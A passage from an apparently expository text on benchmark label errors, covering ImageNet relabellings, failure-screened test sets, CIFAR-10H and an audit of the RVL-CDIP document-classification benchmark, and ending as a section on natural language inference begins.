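The ImageNet scores in the previous section all depend on one label per photograph. Since 2020, several teams have relabelled the same photographs to include the other classes they show. Most models score higher on the new labels. Part of their gains on the old labels came from learning to predict which of the objects in a photograph was the labelled one.

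### How each photograph got one label

ImageNet's makers took their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and entered each class's synonyms into several search engines. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the search query determined the label, so a photograph found by searching for "whippet" could enter the dataset only as a whippet. Crowd workers, told to ignore clutter, then picked the matching pictures from a grid for each class, much as they later did for ImageNet-V2. They never chose between classes or knew what the other classes were.

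A correct ImageNet label means only that the object is somewhere in the picture. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) describes a photograph labelled "picket fence" in which the fence stands behind a groom in a suit and bow tie. ImageNet also has classes for groom, suit and bow tie. Classes can also overlap. An African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", and there are separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Other pictures are unclear, such as a shoreline that could belong to a lake or the sea.

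The same procedure let plain errors through. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a worker who sees only the word "quill" and may accept a picture of a feather boa. The worker would be less likely to do so if "feather boa" were also on the list. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and few workers would notice that a search engine had returned the wrong breed.

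### The first relabellings

Checking every photograph against 1,000 classes is impractical, so the relabellers asked people to judge a shortlist of classes predicted by existing models. Tsipras and colleagues did this for 10,000 validation images and found 2,156 with objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object that differed from the ImageNet label. Models' accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower than usual on the multi-object images, but the gap almost disappeared when naming any of the objects counted as correct.

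Shankar and colleagues called this score multi-label accuracy, meaning the share of images for which a model's top answer is any of the correct labels. Three of them judged every distinct prediction that 72 models made on about 40,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNet-V2, the newly collected test set. By their count, 18.2% of the ImageNet images had more than one correct label. The median model scored 8.9 percentage points higher on multi-label accuracy than on single-label accuracy, and the models' ranking changed little.

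Five of the researchers also took the test, after long training on the classes. The best reached 97.3% on ImageNet, against 95.5% for the best model. Each of the five scored about the same on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while the models lost roughly 5 to 8 points on the new photographs even under multi-label scoring. This complicates the explanation that the new photographs are harder, because they were not noticeably harder for people who knew the classes well. They may still be harder for crowd workers glancing at a grid, which is how Engstrom and colleagues measured difficulty.

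Beyer and colleagues covered the whole validation set. They kept the old label wherever six varied models all agreed with it, and had five raters judge a shortlist of labels for each of the other 24,889 images. The result, called ReaL for "reassessed labels", has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. It leaves out the other 3,163 images, for which no label was accepted. ReaL accuracy is multi-label accuracy measured with these labels.

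Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. The old labels get 90.0% on ReaL when treated as a model's answers, and two of the models did slightly better.

To explain the missing gains, Beyer and colleagues imagined a model that knows all the correct labels for an image and names one at random. If the stored label were chosen arbitrarily from the correct ones, no real model could reliably match it more often than this imaginary one. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so random naming would match the stored label only 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, matched it 71.1% of the time, evidently because it had learned which object ImageNet tends to name.

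Tsipras and colleagues give an example of how a model could learn which of several correct labels ImageNet is likely to use. When a photograph shows a soldier in a pickelhaube, the spiked Prussian helmet, annotators usually consider the uniform the main object. But pictures from a search for "pickelhaube" often contain uniforms, while pictures from a search for "military uniform" rarely contain a pickelhaube, so a model scores best by choosing "pickelhaube" when the helmet is present. Both labels are correct, and learning to prefer one of them doesn't help the model outside ImageNet.

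### Answers that nobody had judged

Shortlists from old models put newer models at a disadvantage. If a new model is the first to name an object, that object is not on the list and the answer counts as wrong. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, measured the effect on a large model that scored 96.3% on the labels of Shankar and colleagues. Five reviewers checked all 676 of its apparent mistakes. In 221 cases, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had judged it. In 140 of these cases, the reviewers accepted the answer or found the stored labels at fault. One of these answers was "bagel" for a picture of an unbaked bagel labelled "dough".

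Of the 676 mistakes, 298 (44%) turned out to be correct or unclear answers, or to have a faulty answer key, and the model's score rose to 97.9%. The score could only go up because the reviewers checked only mistakes. A review of the answers marked correct might have found some that were wrong. The reviewers judged that about 41% of the remaining mistakes would look obviously wrong to a person who knew the classes.

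### An audit of ten test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for errors in ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound. For each set, a trained model flagged items whose stored label looked improbable. Five crowd workers then compared the stored label with the model's alternative, and the item counted as an error if fewer than three chose the stored label. The estimated error rate was 5.8% for ImageNet and averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST's digits to 10.1% for QuickDraw's sketches.

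These are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged items. When experts also reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, the estimate for ImageNet rose to nearly 20%. This figure includes pictures for which both the stored label and the alternative are right. Without those pictures, the experts' results imply that about 9% of the labels are wrong.

Correcting the label errors did not change the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the full test, but it almost reversed their order on the mislabelled pictures alone. When those pictures were scored with the corrected labels instead of the wrong ones, NASNet fell from first to 29th and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. This resembles the example in the first section, where model M scored higher than model N by reproducing errors in the key. The overall ranking stayed the same because pictures with a clear correction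 made up only 2.9% of the test. If they had made up about 9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning the systematic errors in the training labels. But the way they chose the pictures may exaggerate the reversal. A ResNet-50 flagged the pictures, and a correction counted only if the workers agreed with that network's alternative label, which probably favours similar networks. The same doubt applies to their second case, CIFAR-10, where a VGG network flagged the pictures and the small VGG-11 beat the larger VGG-19 on the corrected labels.

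### ReImageNet

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, annotated all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch and called the result ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators instead of hiring crowd workers, and gave them groups of related classes, with a median of seven classes per group. Before labelling, an annotator studied the pictures in each class and wrote a working definition, which often differed from the official one. For instance, the class "ear, spike" is supposed to contain ears of grain in general, but nearly all its pictures show maize.

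The annotators then drew a box around each object that belonged to an ImageNet class and stood out at first viewing. They had initially tried to box every visible object, but some were only a few dozen pixels wide, and the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. Software suggested boxes and classes, which the annotators could accept, change or ignore. In a second pass, which was still under way at publication, they rechecked the pictures with suggestions from multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. An earlier trial had shown that both annotators and models were needed, because when GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators on difficult pictures, they accepted its answer about half the time.

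About 12% of the old labels are wrong by this standard, and 33.3% of the images have several correct labels. The 12% includes the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any ImageNet class. ReImageNet leaves these out of the scoring. On the other images, an answer is correct if it is any of the valid labels:

Accuracy = (number of images i with pᵢ in Lᵢ\*) / (number of images with at least one valid label)

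Here pᵢ is the model's top answer, and Lᵢ\* contains the annotators' labels for the image plus any equivalent classes, such as "notebook computer" for "laptop".

The share of images with several labels is far higher than in earlier relabellings, where it ranged from 11.0% to 21.6%. The photographs are the same, so the share depends heavily on how many objects the annotators are asked to look for.

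The estimate of wrong labels is uncertain too. Guo, whose study of difficult benchmarks gave the earlier figure of 11.1%, compared ReImageNet with ReaL on the 48,912 images where ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision. Leaving out the undecided images lowers the error rate slightly. The two relabellings agree on whether the old label is right for 86% of the images, but two unrelated sets of judgements with these error rates would agree on 77%, because most labels are right. Of the 9,858 labels that are wrong under at least one relabelling, only 3,008 are wrong under both.

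### Which models gained

Relabelling helped some kinds of model much more than others. The supervised models in the table learned from ImageNet's training labels, which came from the same search process as the test labels. The image–text model learned to match pictures with text from the web. The last column gives accuracy on the 4,150 images that have a wrong old label but do contain an object from an ImageNet class. It combines two groups that Volkov and colleagues report separately.

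| Model | Type | Old labels (%) | ReImageNet (%) | Gain (points) | Accuracy where the old label is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5 | 77.6 | 5.1 | 44 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0 | 77.0 | 6.1 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5 | 74.9 | 5.4 | 45 |
| SigLIP2-g | Image–text model | 86.7 | 89.0 | 2.3 | 40 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised | 87.1 | 88.2 | 1.2 | 34 |
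| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.8 | 90.5 | 0.7 | 35 |
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3 | 91.4 | 0.05 | 34 |

EVA-02 is 14 points more accurate than GPT-5.4 overall but 10 points less accurate where the old label is wrong, because it often repeats the wrong label. It matched the old labels about 1,370 more times than it gave acceptable answers on correctly labelled images. The extra matches must be with wrong labels, so EVA-02 repeated the wrong label on at least a third of these images. Some of these repeats are probably ordinary confusion between look-alikes, such as the sidewinder and the Saharan horned viper, which the search engine also mixed up. But the oracle test and the pickelhaube suggest that supervised models also learn ImageNet's labelling habits. When the labels change, these models lose the points those habits earned them, which offsets most of the points they gain for other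 correct answers.

The language models' larger gains may have other causes. These models made more errors on the old labels, so they had more room to improve. The annotators also saw suggestions from models of the same kind, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may have influenced the annotators, even though the suggestions were optional and anonymous.

The new labels reverse the order of 4 of the 45 pairs among the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested (Kendall's tau = 0.82). In all four, an image–text model overtakes one whose answers depend on ImageNet's training labels. EVA-02 stays first and the language models stay last, so the old ranking is unreliable mainly for models that are close together and learned from different data.

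### Is accepting any label too easy?

ReImageNet accepts any of an image's valid labels as correct, so accuracy on it is not directly comparable with single-label scores from the past decade. However, accuracy barely depends on the number of labels. EVA-02 correctly classifies 91.5% of single-label images and 92.3% of those with six or more labels. Volkov and colleagues explain that images with many labels tend to be complex scenes with many small objects, which are harder to classify, and that this cancels the advantage of having more correct answers.

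They therefore also offer a test with one correct label per picture. To make each crop, they expand a box in every direction until it would touch another box, excluding boxes that already overlap. This produces 38,628 crops, which each contain exactly one annotated object and cover 82% of the original picture on average.

All the models do worse on the crops. EVA-02 falls from 91.4% to 77.8%, SigLIP2-g from 89.0% to 78.9% and Gemma 4 from 75.4% to 65.8%. EVA-02 thus loses its lead to SigLIP2-g, but the switch from multi-label scoring may not be the reason. On the 31,448 whole photographs that have one valid label and so, like the crops, allow only one answer, EVA-02 still leads SigLIP2-g by 91.5% to 89.7%. Cropping addresses the objection about scoring but also changes the task, because it removes context and often centres on objects that were small or off to one side in the original. Supervised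 models trained on whole photographs may depend more on the usual framing.

### Benchmarks built from models' failures

Wrong labels do much more damage when builders select test items by how models perform on them. As models approach the top of a benchmark, builders often make a harder one by keeping only the items that current models get wrong, a method Guo calls a failure screen. The screen is meant to collect difficult pictures, but it also keeps mislabelled pictures that the models identified correctly.

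Guo ran such screens on ImageNet's validation images with 103 classifiers, using ReImageNet to check the labels. Of the images that all 66 supervised models in the main group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. When ReaL was used to check the labels instead, the 61% rose to 69%. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of difficult image a builder would hope to find.

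The arithmetic is simple. If a share π of all labels is wrong, a share c of the wrongly labelled images survives the screen, and a share f of all images survives, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

θ = π·c/f

This screen kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones. As a result, wrong labels went from being rare in the full set to being the majority among the images kept. With stricter screens, the share of wrong labels among the kept images rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the share of images kept halved.

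The estimated share of wrong labels differs between two benchmarks built from pictures that models misclassified. ImageNet-Hard contains pictures from several ImageNet-style datasets that CLIP, an image–text model, misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. About half come from ImageNet itself, and in 32% of those, ReImageNet's annotators found none of the accepted answers. ImageNet-A contains web pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. One annotator, who could not see any model's answers, checked a sample of 200 and could decide on 140. Of those, 10% had wrong labels, which is no higher than in ImageNet. This estimate is rough, because the share in the whole sample would be 7% if the other 60 labels were all right and 37% if they were all wrong.

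After the screen for ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures of single objects, and this selection probably removed many labelling errors. The screen also limited the model to 200 classes. When Guo reran the screen on ImageNet, this limit greatly reduced the number of surviving images without raising the share of wrong labels among them. With fewer classes to choose from, the model made fewer mistakes on both correctly and wrongly labelled pictures.

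The effect of correcting ImageNet-Hard's labels depends on whether the old labels still count as correct. Lenient scoring accepts both the old label and the classes ReImageNet's annotators found, which raises the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet half from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepts only the classes that are in the picture and leaves out pictures with no ImageNet class. On the remaining pictures, the same model's accuracy rises from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be due to chance. The model gains credit for about a quarter of its former errors but loses credit for 13% of its former successes, where the old label named an object that isn't in the picture. Because lenient scoring can only raise a score, most of the eight-point gain is weak evidence of how accurate the model is.

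Rankings again changed less than the scores of individual models. Two language models supplied corrections for a sample of 598 ImageNet-Hard pictures. Kendall's tau between the original and corrected rankings was 0.90, which means that about one pair of models in twenty changed order. With strict scoring on the ImageNet half, tau was 0.93, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

Small changes in rank can still alter a conclusion about generalisation. Guo checked whether 22 image–text models did better on ImageNet-Hard than supervised models with the same ImageNet accuracy. On average, the image–text models scored 3.7 points lower with the original answers but 2.1 points higher with the corrected ones. However, this reversal depends on corrections made by language models. On the half with human corrections, the image–text models remained behind, though the gap narrowed from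 12.5 points to 8.4.

Some images are hard for models even though their labels are correct. Guo took the images that at least 50 of the 66 supervised models got wrong and kept the 444 that, according to both relabellings, show one object and are correctly labelled. Another 36 models, which were not used to select the images, averaged 44% accuracy on these, compared with 22% on the set before this filtering and 79% on the full validation set.

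### Fifty votes per image on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has far fewer wrong labels. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements of its 10,000 test images, about 51 per image. Participants saw one picture at a time, surrounded by the ten class names in shuffled order, and clicked the best match. Every 20 trials, they were shown an obvious picture to check their attention. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records each image's label distribution, meaning the share of votes each class received.

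Guo found that the most popular answer differs from the stored label for only 0.8% of the images. Several differences from ImageNet probably help explain this low rate. CIFAR-10's classes are broad and barely overlap, so participants didn't have to make fine distinctions, such as between breeds of terrier. They also saw all the classes at once, while ImageNet's workers saw only one. And they had to choose a single answer, so although their votes can show that a picture looks like either a cat or a dog, they had no way to record that it contains both.

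Annotators can disagree a lot about an image even when its majority label is stable. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on these images twice, once with the stored labels and once with the vote shares. The vote shares raised accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images from 83.5% to 84.5%. On ImageNet pictures of related things, such as zebras for the class "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The minority votes therefore helped the networks generalise somewhat better to new images, from both the same source and a different one.

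Even when few of a benchmark's labels are wrong, mislabelled images can make up a large share of those left after screening for classifier failures. Guo's most accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers rarely missed a correctly labelled picture, so few such pictures remained after the strictest screens. One screen left 13 of 10,000 images, and 7 of those 13 had the wrong label.

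## Scanned documents: overlap, wrong labels and stamped codes measured together

The studies of CIFAR and ImageNet mostly examined one fault at a time. RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents, has wrong labels, near-duplicates and stamped codes that models can use as a shortcut, often on the same pages. In an audit from October 2026, Larson and Leach measured how these faults affect scores, separately and together.

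Harley, Ufkes and Derpanis (2015) introduced the RVL-CDIP benchmark in *Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Nets for Document Image Classification and Retrieval*. It has 400,000 page images in 16 classes, such as letter, memo, invoice and resume, with 320,000 for training and 40,000 each for validation and testing. The pages come from about seven million documents made public through litigation against US tobacco companies. Early image networks scored between 88% and 91%, and the best reported score is now 98.8%, from the LayoutLLM model. Of 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed, 23 tested document classification only on RVL-CDIP.

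### Reviewing every label

Harley and colleagues published no definitions of the classes, and it is not clear who assigned the original labels. Larson and Leach therefore had to write definitions before they could call any label wrong. They based these on what they found in 1,000 pages from each class, and when the same kind of page appeared in two classes, they assigned it to the one where it was more common. Scanned cheques, for example, made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoices, so they counted cheques as budgets.

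Seven student volunteers then checked all 400,000 pages over about two years. They worked in batches of 1,000 pages from a single class and marked whether each page fitted that class with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" but only a sample of the "yes" answers, so wrong labels are more likely to have been missed than correct labels are to have been marked as wrong.

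The 10.5% of labels that the audit counts as erroneous fall into three groups:

- 5.17% of pages fit none of the 16 classes.
- 3.84% belong in a different class.
- 1.49% fit several classes, including the stored one.

The pages in the last group are ambiguous rather than mislabelled, because their stored label is one of the defensible ones. Without them, the share of label errors is 9.0%. The reviewers could not decide about a further 1%.

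The letter class has by far the highest error rate, at 31.3%, compared with 1.5% for resumes. Under the new definitions, a letter typically has a letterhead and often opens with "Dear", while a memo is internal correspondence, often with headings such as "To", "From" and "Subject". The reviewers moved 3,878 letters to other classes, including 3,253 to the memo class, but moved only 92 memos to the letter class. The errors therefore run mostly in one direction, which makes them easier for a model to learn than random errors.

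These rates depend on the auditors' definitions. Larson and Leach acknowledge that the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear and that another team would draw it differently. *On Evaluation of Document Classification using RVL-CDIP* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, sampled 1,000 pages per class and estimated an error rate of 16.9% for letters. The share of letters that belonged in another class was similar in the two reviews, at 13.5% and 15.5%. Most of the increase in the later review came from pages judged to fit no class, whose share rose from 3.4% to 15.3%. That judgement depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers read the definitions.

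The auditors measured chance-corrected agreement of 0.74 between annotators on 1,500 pages from five classes, including letter and memo. The sample did not include budget, invoice, questionnaire or form, the four classes with the highest error rates after letter.

### Reproduced errors in a score of 98.8%

In the test split, 2,511 pages fit no class and 1,166 belong in a different class, so 3,677 of the 40,000 pages are mislabelled. If a model scores 98.8%, its answer differs from the stored label on only 480 pages. Even if all 480 were mislabelled, the model would still have given the wrong stored label for the other 3,197, which is 87% of the mislabelled pages.

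Some of these matches involve placeholder pages from the archive that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", most of which are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholders in the test split. The benchmark counts that prediction as correct for 43 of the placeholders.

The auditors could not rerun LayoutLLM, but they tested other models for the same tendency to repeat wrong labels. LayoutLMv3 reads a page's image, its text and the position of each word. On the 1,166 pages that belong in another class, it repeated the old label 75.8% of the time and gave the corrected one 15.7%. On the same pages, a linear classifier that uses only word frequencies repeated the old label 56.8% of the time and gave the corrected one 34.6%.

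Larson and Leach then corrected those 1,166 labels and removed the 3,553 test pages that fit no class, fit several or remained undecided. Most of the trained models scored higher without retraining, by up to 2.2 points, but the two that had scored highest on the old labels, LayoutLMv3 and Donut, lost 0.2 and 0.3 points. A linear classifier that combines word frequencies with image features from SigLIP, an image–text model, had trailed LayoutLMv3 by 1.7 points on the old labels and led it by 0.2 on the corrected ones. When the auditors retrained both on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 led again, with 97.5% against 97.1%. It had fallen behind because it had learned the old errors more thoroughly, not because it was worse at learning to classify documents.

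### Why automatic error detection failed

A full review takes years, so software that could find wrong labels would be valuable. Northcutt and colleagues used one such method, confident learning, to audit ten test sets. It flags labels to which a model trained on the benchmark itself assigns a low probability.

Larson and Leach tried confident learning on the RVL-CDIP test split with eleven models. Their review had found 11.8% of the test labels wrong, ambiguous or undecided, but confident learning estimated an error rate of only 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. It flagged between 10.5% and 22.8% of the faulty labels, and the fewest when used with LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model.

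Confident learning works when labelling errors are rare and scattered, because a model that has learned mostly correct labels will give a low probability to a wrong one. In RVL-CDIP, the same labelling errors occur in the training and test data. A model learns them in training and predicts them with high confidence, so a model that fits the benchmark better can be worse at finding the benchmark's wrong labels.

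Confident learning found the labels that reviewers could correct only about as often as the rest, so the failure doesn't seem to come from pages that fit no class, where the model has no better label to predict. Some of the "missed" errors may be differences of definition, since no model could have learned boundaries that the auditors wrote down later. This may explain some of the missed letters, but hardly the placeholder pages. Larson and Leach present the failure as a well-supported hypothesis from one dataset. At the least, a small number of flagged labels is weak evidence that a benchmark has few errors.

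### Copies and filled-in forms

The auditors counted both second scans of the same page and "template matches" as near-duplicates. A template match is their term for two copies of one form with different details filled in, such as two different purchase orders.

Standard tools for finding duplicate images reduce each image to a short fingerprint. They miss many of these pairs because scanner noise and filled-in details both change the fingerprint. Larson and Leach therefore searched in two stages:

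1. CLIP, an image–text model, turned each page into a list of 512 numbers. For each test page, they kept the ten training pages with the most similar lists.
2. They compared each of these pairs in detail. One program matched small visual features between the images, and another measured how much of the text the two pages shared. A pair counted as a duplicate if it had at least 100 matching features and a text similarity of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

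On 1,472 pairs the auditors had judged by hand, this procedure made no false matches and found 82.9% of the true ones. They had chosen the thresholds using the same pairs, so the full search may include a few false matches. The procedure also misses any copy that was not among the ten candidates.

The search found a near-duplicate in the training data for 35.2% of the test pages. The share was 82.2% for specifications and 68.8% for invoices, which often use standard forms, but only 4.0% for handwritten pages. The overall share was almost the same for the validation pages, at 35.4%, so the duplicates must be spread throughout the collection, and splitting the pages again at random would not remove the overlap.

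It is debatable whether template matches should count as overlap. Larson and Leach argue that the task is to name a document's type, which depends mostly on layout, and that two copies of a form have the same layout. They add that models on this benchmark rely heavily on layout and incidental marks, so a repeated layout raises scores. But an organisation that sorts its own paperwork will keep receiving the same forms, and recognising a familiar form with new details is useful generalisation to new pages from the same source. Template matches belong in a test of that ability, though they inflate a score meant to show how well a model handles forms it has never seen. The 35.2% figure combines both kinds of overlap, so it does not show how much would remain under a stricter definition.

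Models trained on the original labels scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower on the 25,923 test pages without a detected near-duplicate than on the full test set. LayoutLMv3 fell from 94.8% to 93.0%, which implies that it got about 98% of the pages with a detected near-duplicate right.

The remaining pages could be harder, so Larson and Leach also tested zero-shot models, which are given the class names but are not trained on RVL-CDIP. Leaving out the duplicated pages changed the scores of five models that classified page images, and one that read the text, by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, which suggests that the remaining pages are not harder in general. The evidence is weaker for models that rely on text, because the scores of four large language models that read the pages' text changed by between −2.6 and +0.3 points.

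### Litigation codes as a shortcut

The parties to the litigation stamped serial numbers on pages to keep track of documents, and 92% of a sample of 11,200 pages had at least one. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same class, even though the numbers have nothing to do with what makes a page a letter or an invoice. This may be because the companies kept similar documents in the same files and numbered them together.

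Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the codes alone, without the rest of the page. Guessing would get about 6% of the pages right. Accuracy rose as they gave the classifier more information:

| Information about the codes (each row adds to the one above) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Position, size and number of codes on the page | 42.0 |
| Length, and counts of digits and letters | 44.9 |
| Format and first one to five characters | 58.4 |
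| Classes of the training pages with the nearest numbers | 66.5 |
| Details of a second code, and how legible the codes are | 69.2 |

The codes predict some classes much better than others. About 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with a 5, and the classifier recognised 94% of them, compared with only 36% of letters. Some of the accuracy from neighbouring numbers is due to overlap, because near-duplicates and pages of the same document can have adjacent numbers and end up in different splits.

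This experiment shows that the codes contain information about the labels, but not that ordinary models use it. To test whether they do, the auditors erased the codes from the test pages. The image-only models they had trained on the original labels lost 3.1 to 4.8 points, and Donut fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. Four zero-shot image–text models gained 0.3 to 1.8 points on the same pages, so erasing the codes did not make the pages harder to classify. The losses may understate how much models rely on the codes, because the white rectangles left behind still show each code's position and size.

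The losses were largest on the 3,553 pages without a single clear class. The image-only models lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on those pages, but only 2.2 to 3.6 on the others. When a page's content does not support its stored label, a model can use the stamped code to infer where in the archive the page came from, and so its probable label. This helps to explain why confident learning failed. A model can be confident in a wrong label because of the code, or because its training data included a copy of the page with the same wrong label. Nearly half of the 1,166 test pages that belong in another class have a near-duplicate in the training data.

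### Correcting all three faults together

The auditors retrained 13 models under different combinations of corrections. The table shows the results for six of them, as percentage-point changes from the original score, calculated from unrounded scores. To correct the labels or remove the codes, the auditors changed both the training data and the test. For duplicates, they removed only the affected test pages.

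| Model | Original score (%) | Labels corrected | Duplicates removed | Codes removed | Sum of the three | All three together | Final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (image, text and layout) | 94.8 | +2.7 | −1.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +1.7 | 96.5 |
| Word frequencies with SigLIP features | 93.1 | +4.0 | −2.5 | −0.3 | +1.3 | +2.9 | 96.0 |
| DiT (image) | 92.8 | +3.2 | −2.3 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +1.6 | 94.3 |
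| RoBERTa (text) | 92.5 | +3.5 | −2.8 | −0.9 | −0.2 | +1.6 | 94.1 |
| AlexNet (image) | 89.3 | +3.5 | −3.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.9 | 90.2 |
| Word frequencies only | 88.9 | +4.5 | −4.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +1.3 | 90.3 |

Across all 13 models, correcting the labels raised scores by 2.7 to 4.5 points, removing duplicates lowered them by 1.8 to 4.2, and removing the codes lowered them by 0.2 to 1.0. All three corrections together raised scores by 0.9 to 2.9 points, 1.2 to 1.8 points more than the sum of the separate effects.

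RoBERTa's results show why the separate effects cannot simply be added. Together, they would lower its score slightly (3.5 − 2.8 − 0.9 = −0.2 points). But once the labels are correct, removing duplicates lowers the score by 1.6 points instead of 2.8, and then removing the codes lowers it by 0.3 instead of 0.9. The score therefore actually rises by 1.6 points (3.5 − 1.6 − 0.3).

Removing duplicates lowers accuracy less after the labels are corrected, because pages without a near-duplicate have more faulty labels (13.1%) than pages with one (9.4%). On the original benchmark, these faulty labels cause some of the drop in accuracy that seems to come from removing duplicates. Across classes, error rates and duplication rates are almost uncorrelated, although specifications have many duplicates and few errors, and letters have the reverse. The stamped codes also matter less after correction, because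 models had used them mostly to predict labels that the page did not support.

The final scores exclude pages without a single clear class, so they measure something different from the original scores. LayoutLMv3's 96.5% is its accuracy on tobacco-archive pages with one clear class and no detected near-duplicate. Overlap also remains in pretraining, the general training before a model learns the classes. DiT, LayoutLM and LayoutLMv3 were all pretrained on the archive RVL-CDIP was drawn from, including the test pages and their codes. That training did not use the class labels, but it may still have helped, and the auditors did not measure by how much.

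The corrections had little effect on the ranking. By the published scores, 5 of the 78 pairs among the 13 retrained models changed order, and the models in each of those pairs had originally scored within 0.6 points of each other. Scores at the top of the leaderboard are often that close.

The choice of character-recognition software also complicates comparisons between papers. RVL-CDIP provides only images, so anyone who tests a text model must first extract the text. Switching from Tesseract, a free program, to Amazon's Textract raised the accuracy of otherwise identical models by 4.1 to 8.3 points, while the published scores of successive versions of LayoutLM differ by only 0.2 to 0.8 points.

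### Documents from other sources

The corrected test still contains only old papers from one industry. To test models on other documents, Larson and Leach used RVL-CDIP-N, a set of 1,002 pages that their group had collected from public records and the web. Most are newer than the pages in the tobacco archive, and many never existed on paper. The set covers 12 of the 16 classes, has no litigation codes and includes only clear examples of each class.

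| Model | RVL-CDIP test, original labels (%) | RVL-CDIP-N, trained on original labels (%) | RVL-CDIP-N, trained on corrected labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8 | 83.7 | 97.2 |
| LayoutLM (text and layout) | 93.4 | 91.0 | 96.7 |
| Word frequencies with SigLIP features | 93.1 | 89.8 | 97.3 |
| DiT | 92.8 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| RoBERTa | 92.5 | 88.8 | 92.5 |
| AlexNet | 89.3 | 61.4 | 73.1 |
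| Word frequencies only | 88.9 | 84.6 | 85.7 |

The seven image-only models trained on the original labels scored 22 to 28 points lower on RVL-CDIP-N than on the benchmark. SigLIP 2, a zero-shot model, got 93.1% of the RVL-CDIP-N pages right and only 54.0% of the original test pages, so the new pages are much easier for a model that has not learned the archive's conventions. Harder pages therefore don't explain the drop, whereas ImageNet-V2 lowered scores largely because its pictures were harder than intended.

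The ranking also changed much more than it did between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. LayoutLMv3 had the highest benchmark score of the 13 retrained models, but five of them beat it on RVL-CDIP-N, including the classifier that uses only word frequencies. The benchmark ranking was a poor guide for choosing between models that use text and models that use only the image.

Training on the corrected labels improved all 13 models on RVL-CDIP-N, by 9.5 points on average. An earlier study, *Revising RVL-CDIP* (Larson, 2026), reported an average gain of 8.1 points for supervised models. The gains on the benchmark's own test split were much smaller, so scores there understated how much the wrong labels had harmed the models.

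The size of some gains depends on the mix of pages in RVL-CDIP-N. LayoutLMv3 gained 13.4 points, almost entirely on the 176 handwritten pages. It recognised between 16% and 31% of those before the correction, depending on the training run, and 93% afterwards. When every class is weighted equally, its gain falls to 7.2 points. The auditors also labelled RVL-CDIP-N according to their own definitions, which gave the retrained models an advantage on any page where those definitions mattered. They used only clear examples, which should have kept that advantage small.

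Removing the codes from the training pages did not produce a similar improvement. For image-only models trained on corrected labels, it lowered accuracy on RVL-CDIP-N by 1.4 to 3.3 points. The wrong labels therefore hurt these models' performance on documents from other sources much more than the codes did.

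## Sentence pairs: shortcuts and readers who disagree

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A model must take the premise as true and answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from it, "contradiction" if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", few readers would dispute that the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows. People disagree about other pairs. In one, the premise describes someone gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the hypothesis is that the person is "falling to safety with the parachute". Of a hundred people who answered, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

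For years researchers used this task as a general test of language understanding. The best-known datasets are SNLI, whose premises are photograph captions, and MNLI, whose premises come from many kinds of text, including fiction, letters and telephone calls. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Their writing habits left shortcuts in the data, and some of the pairs have no single right label.

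### Finding the label without the premise

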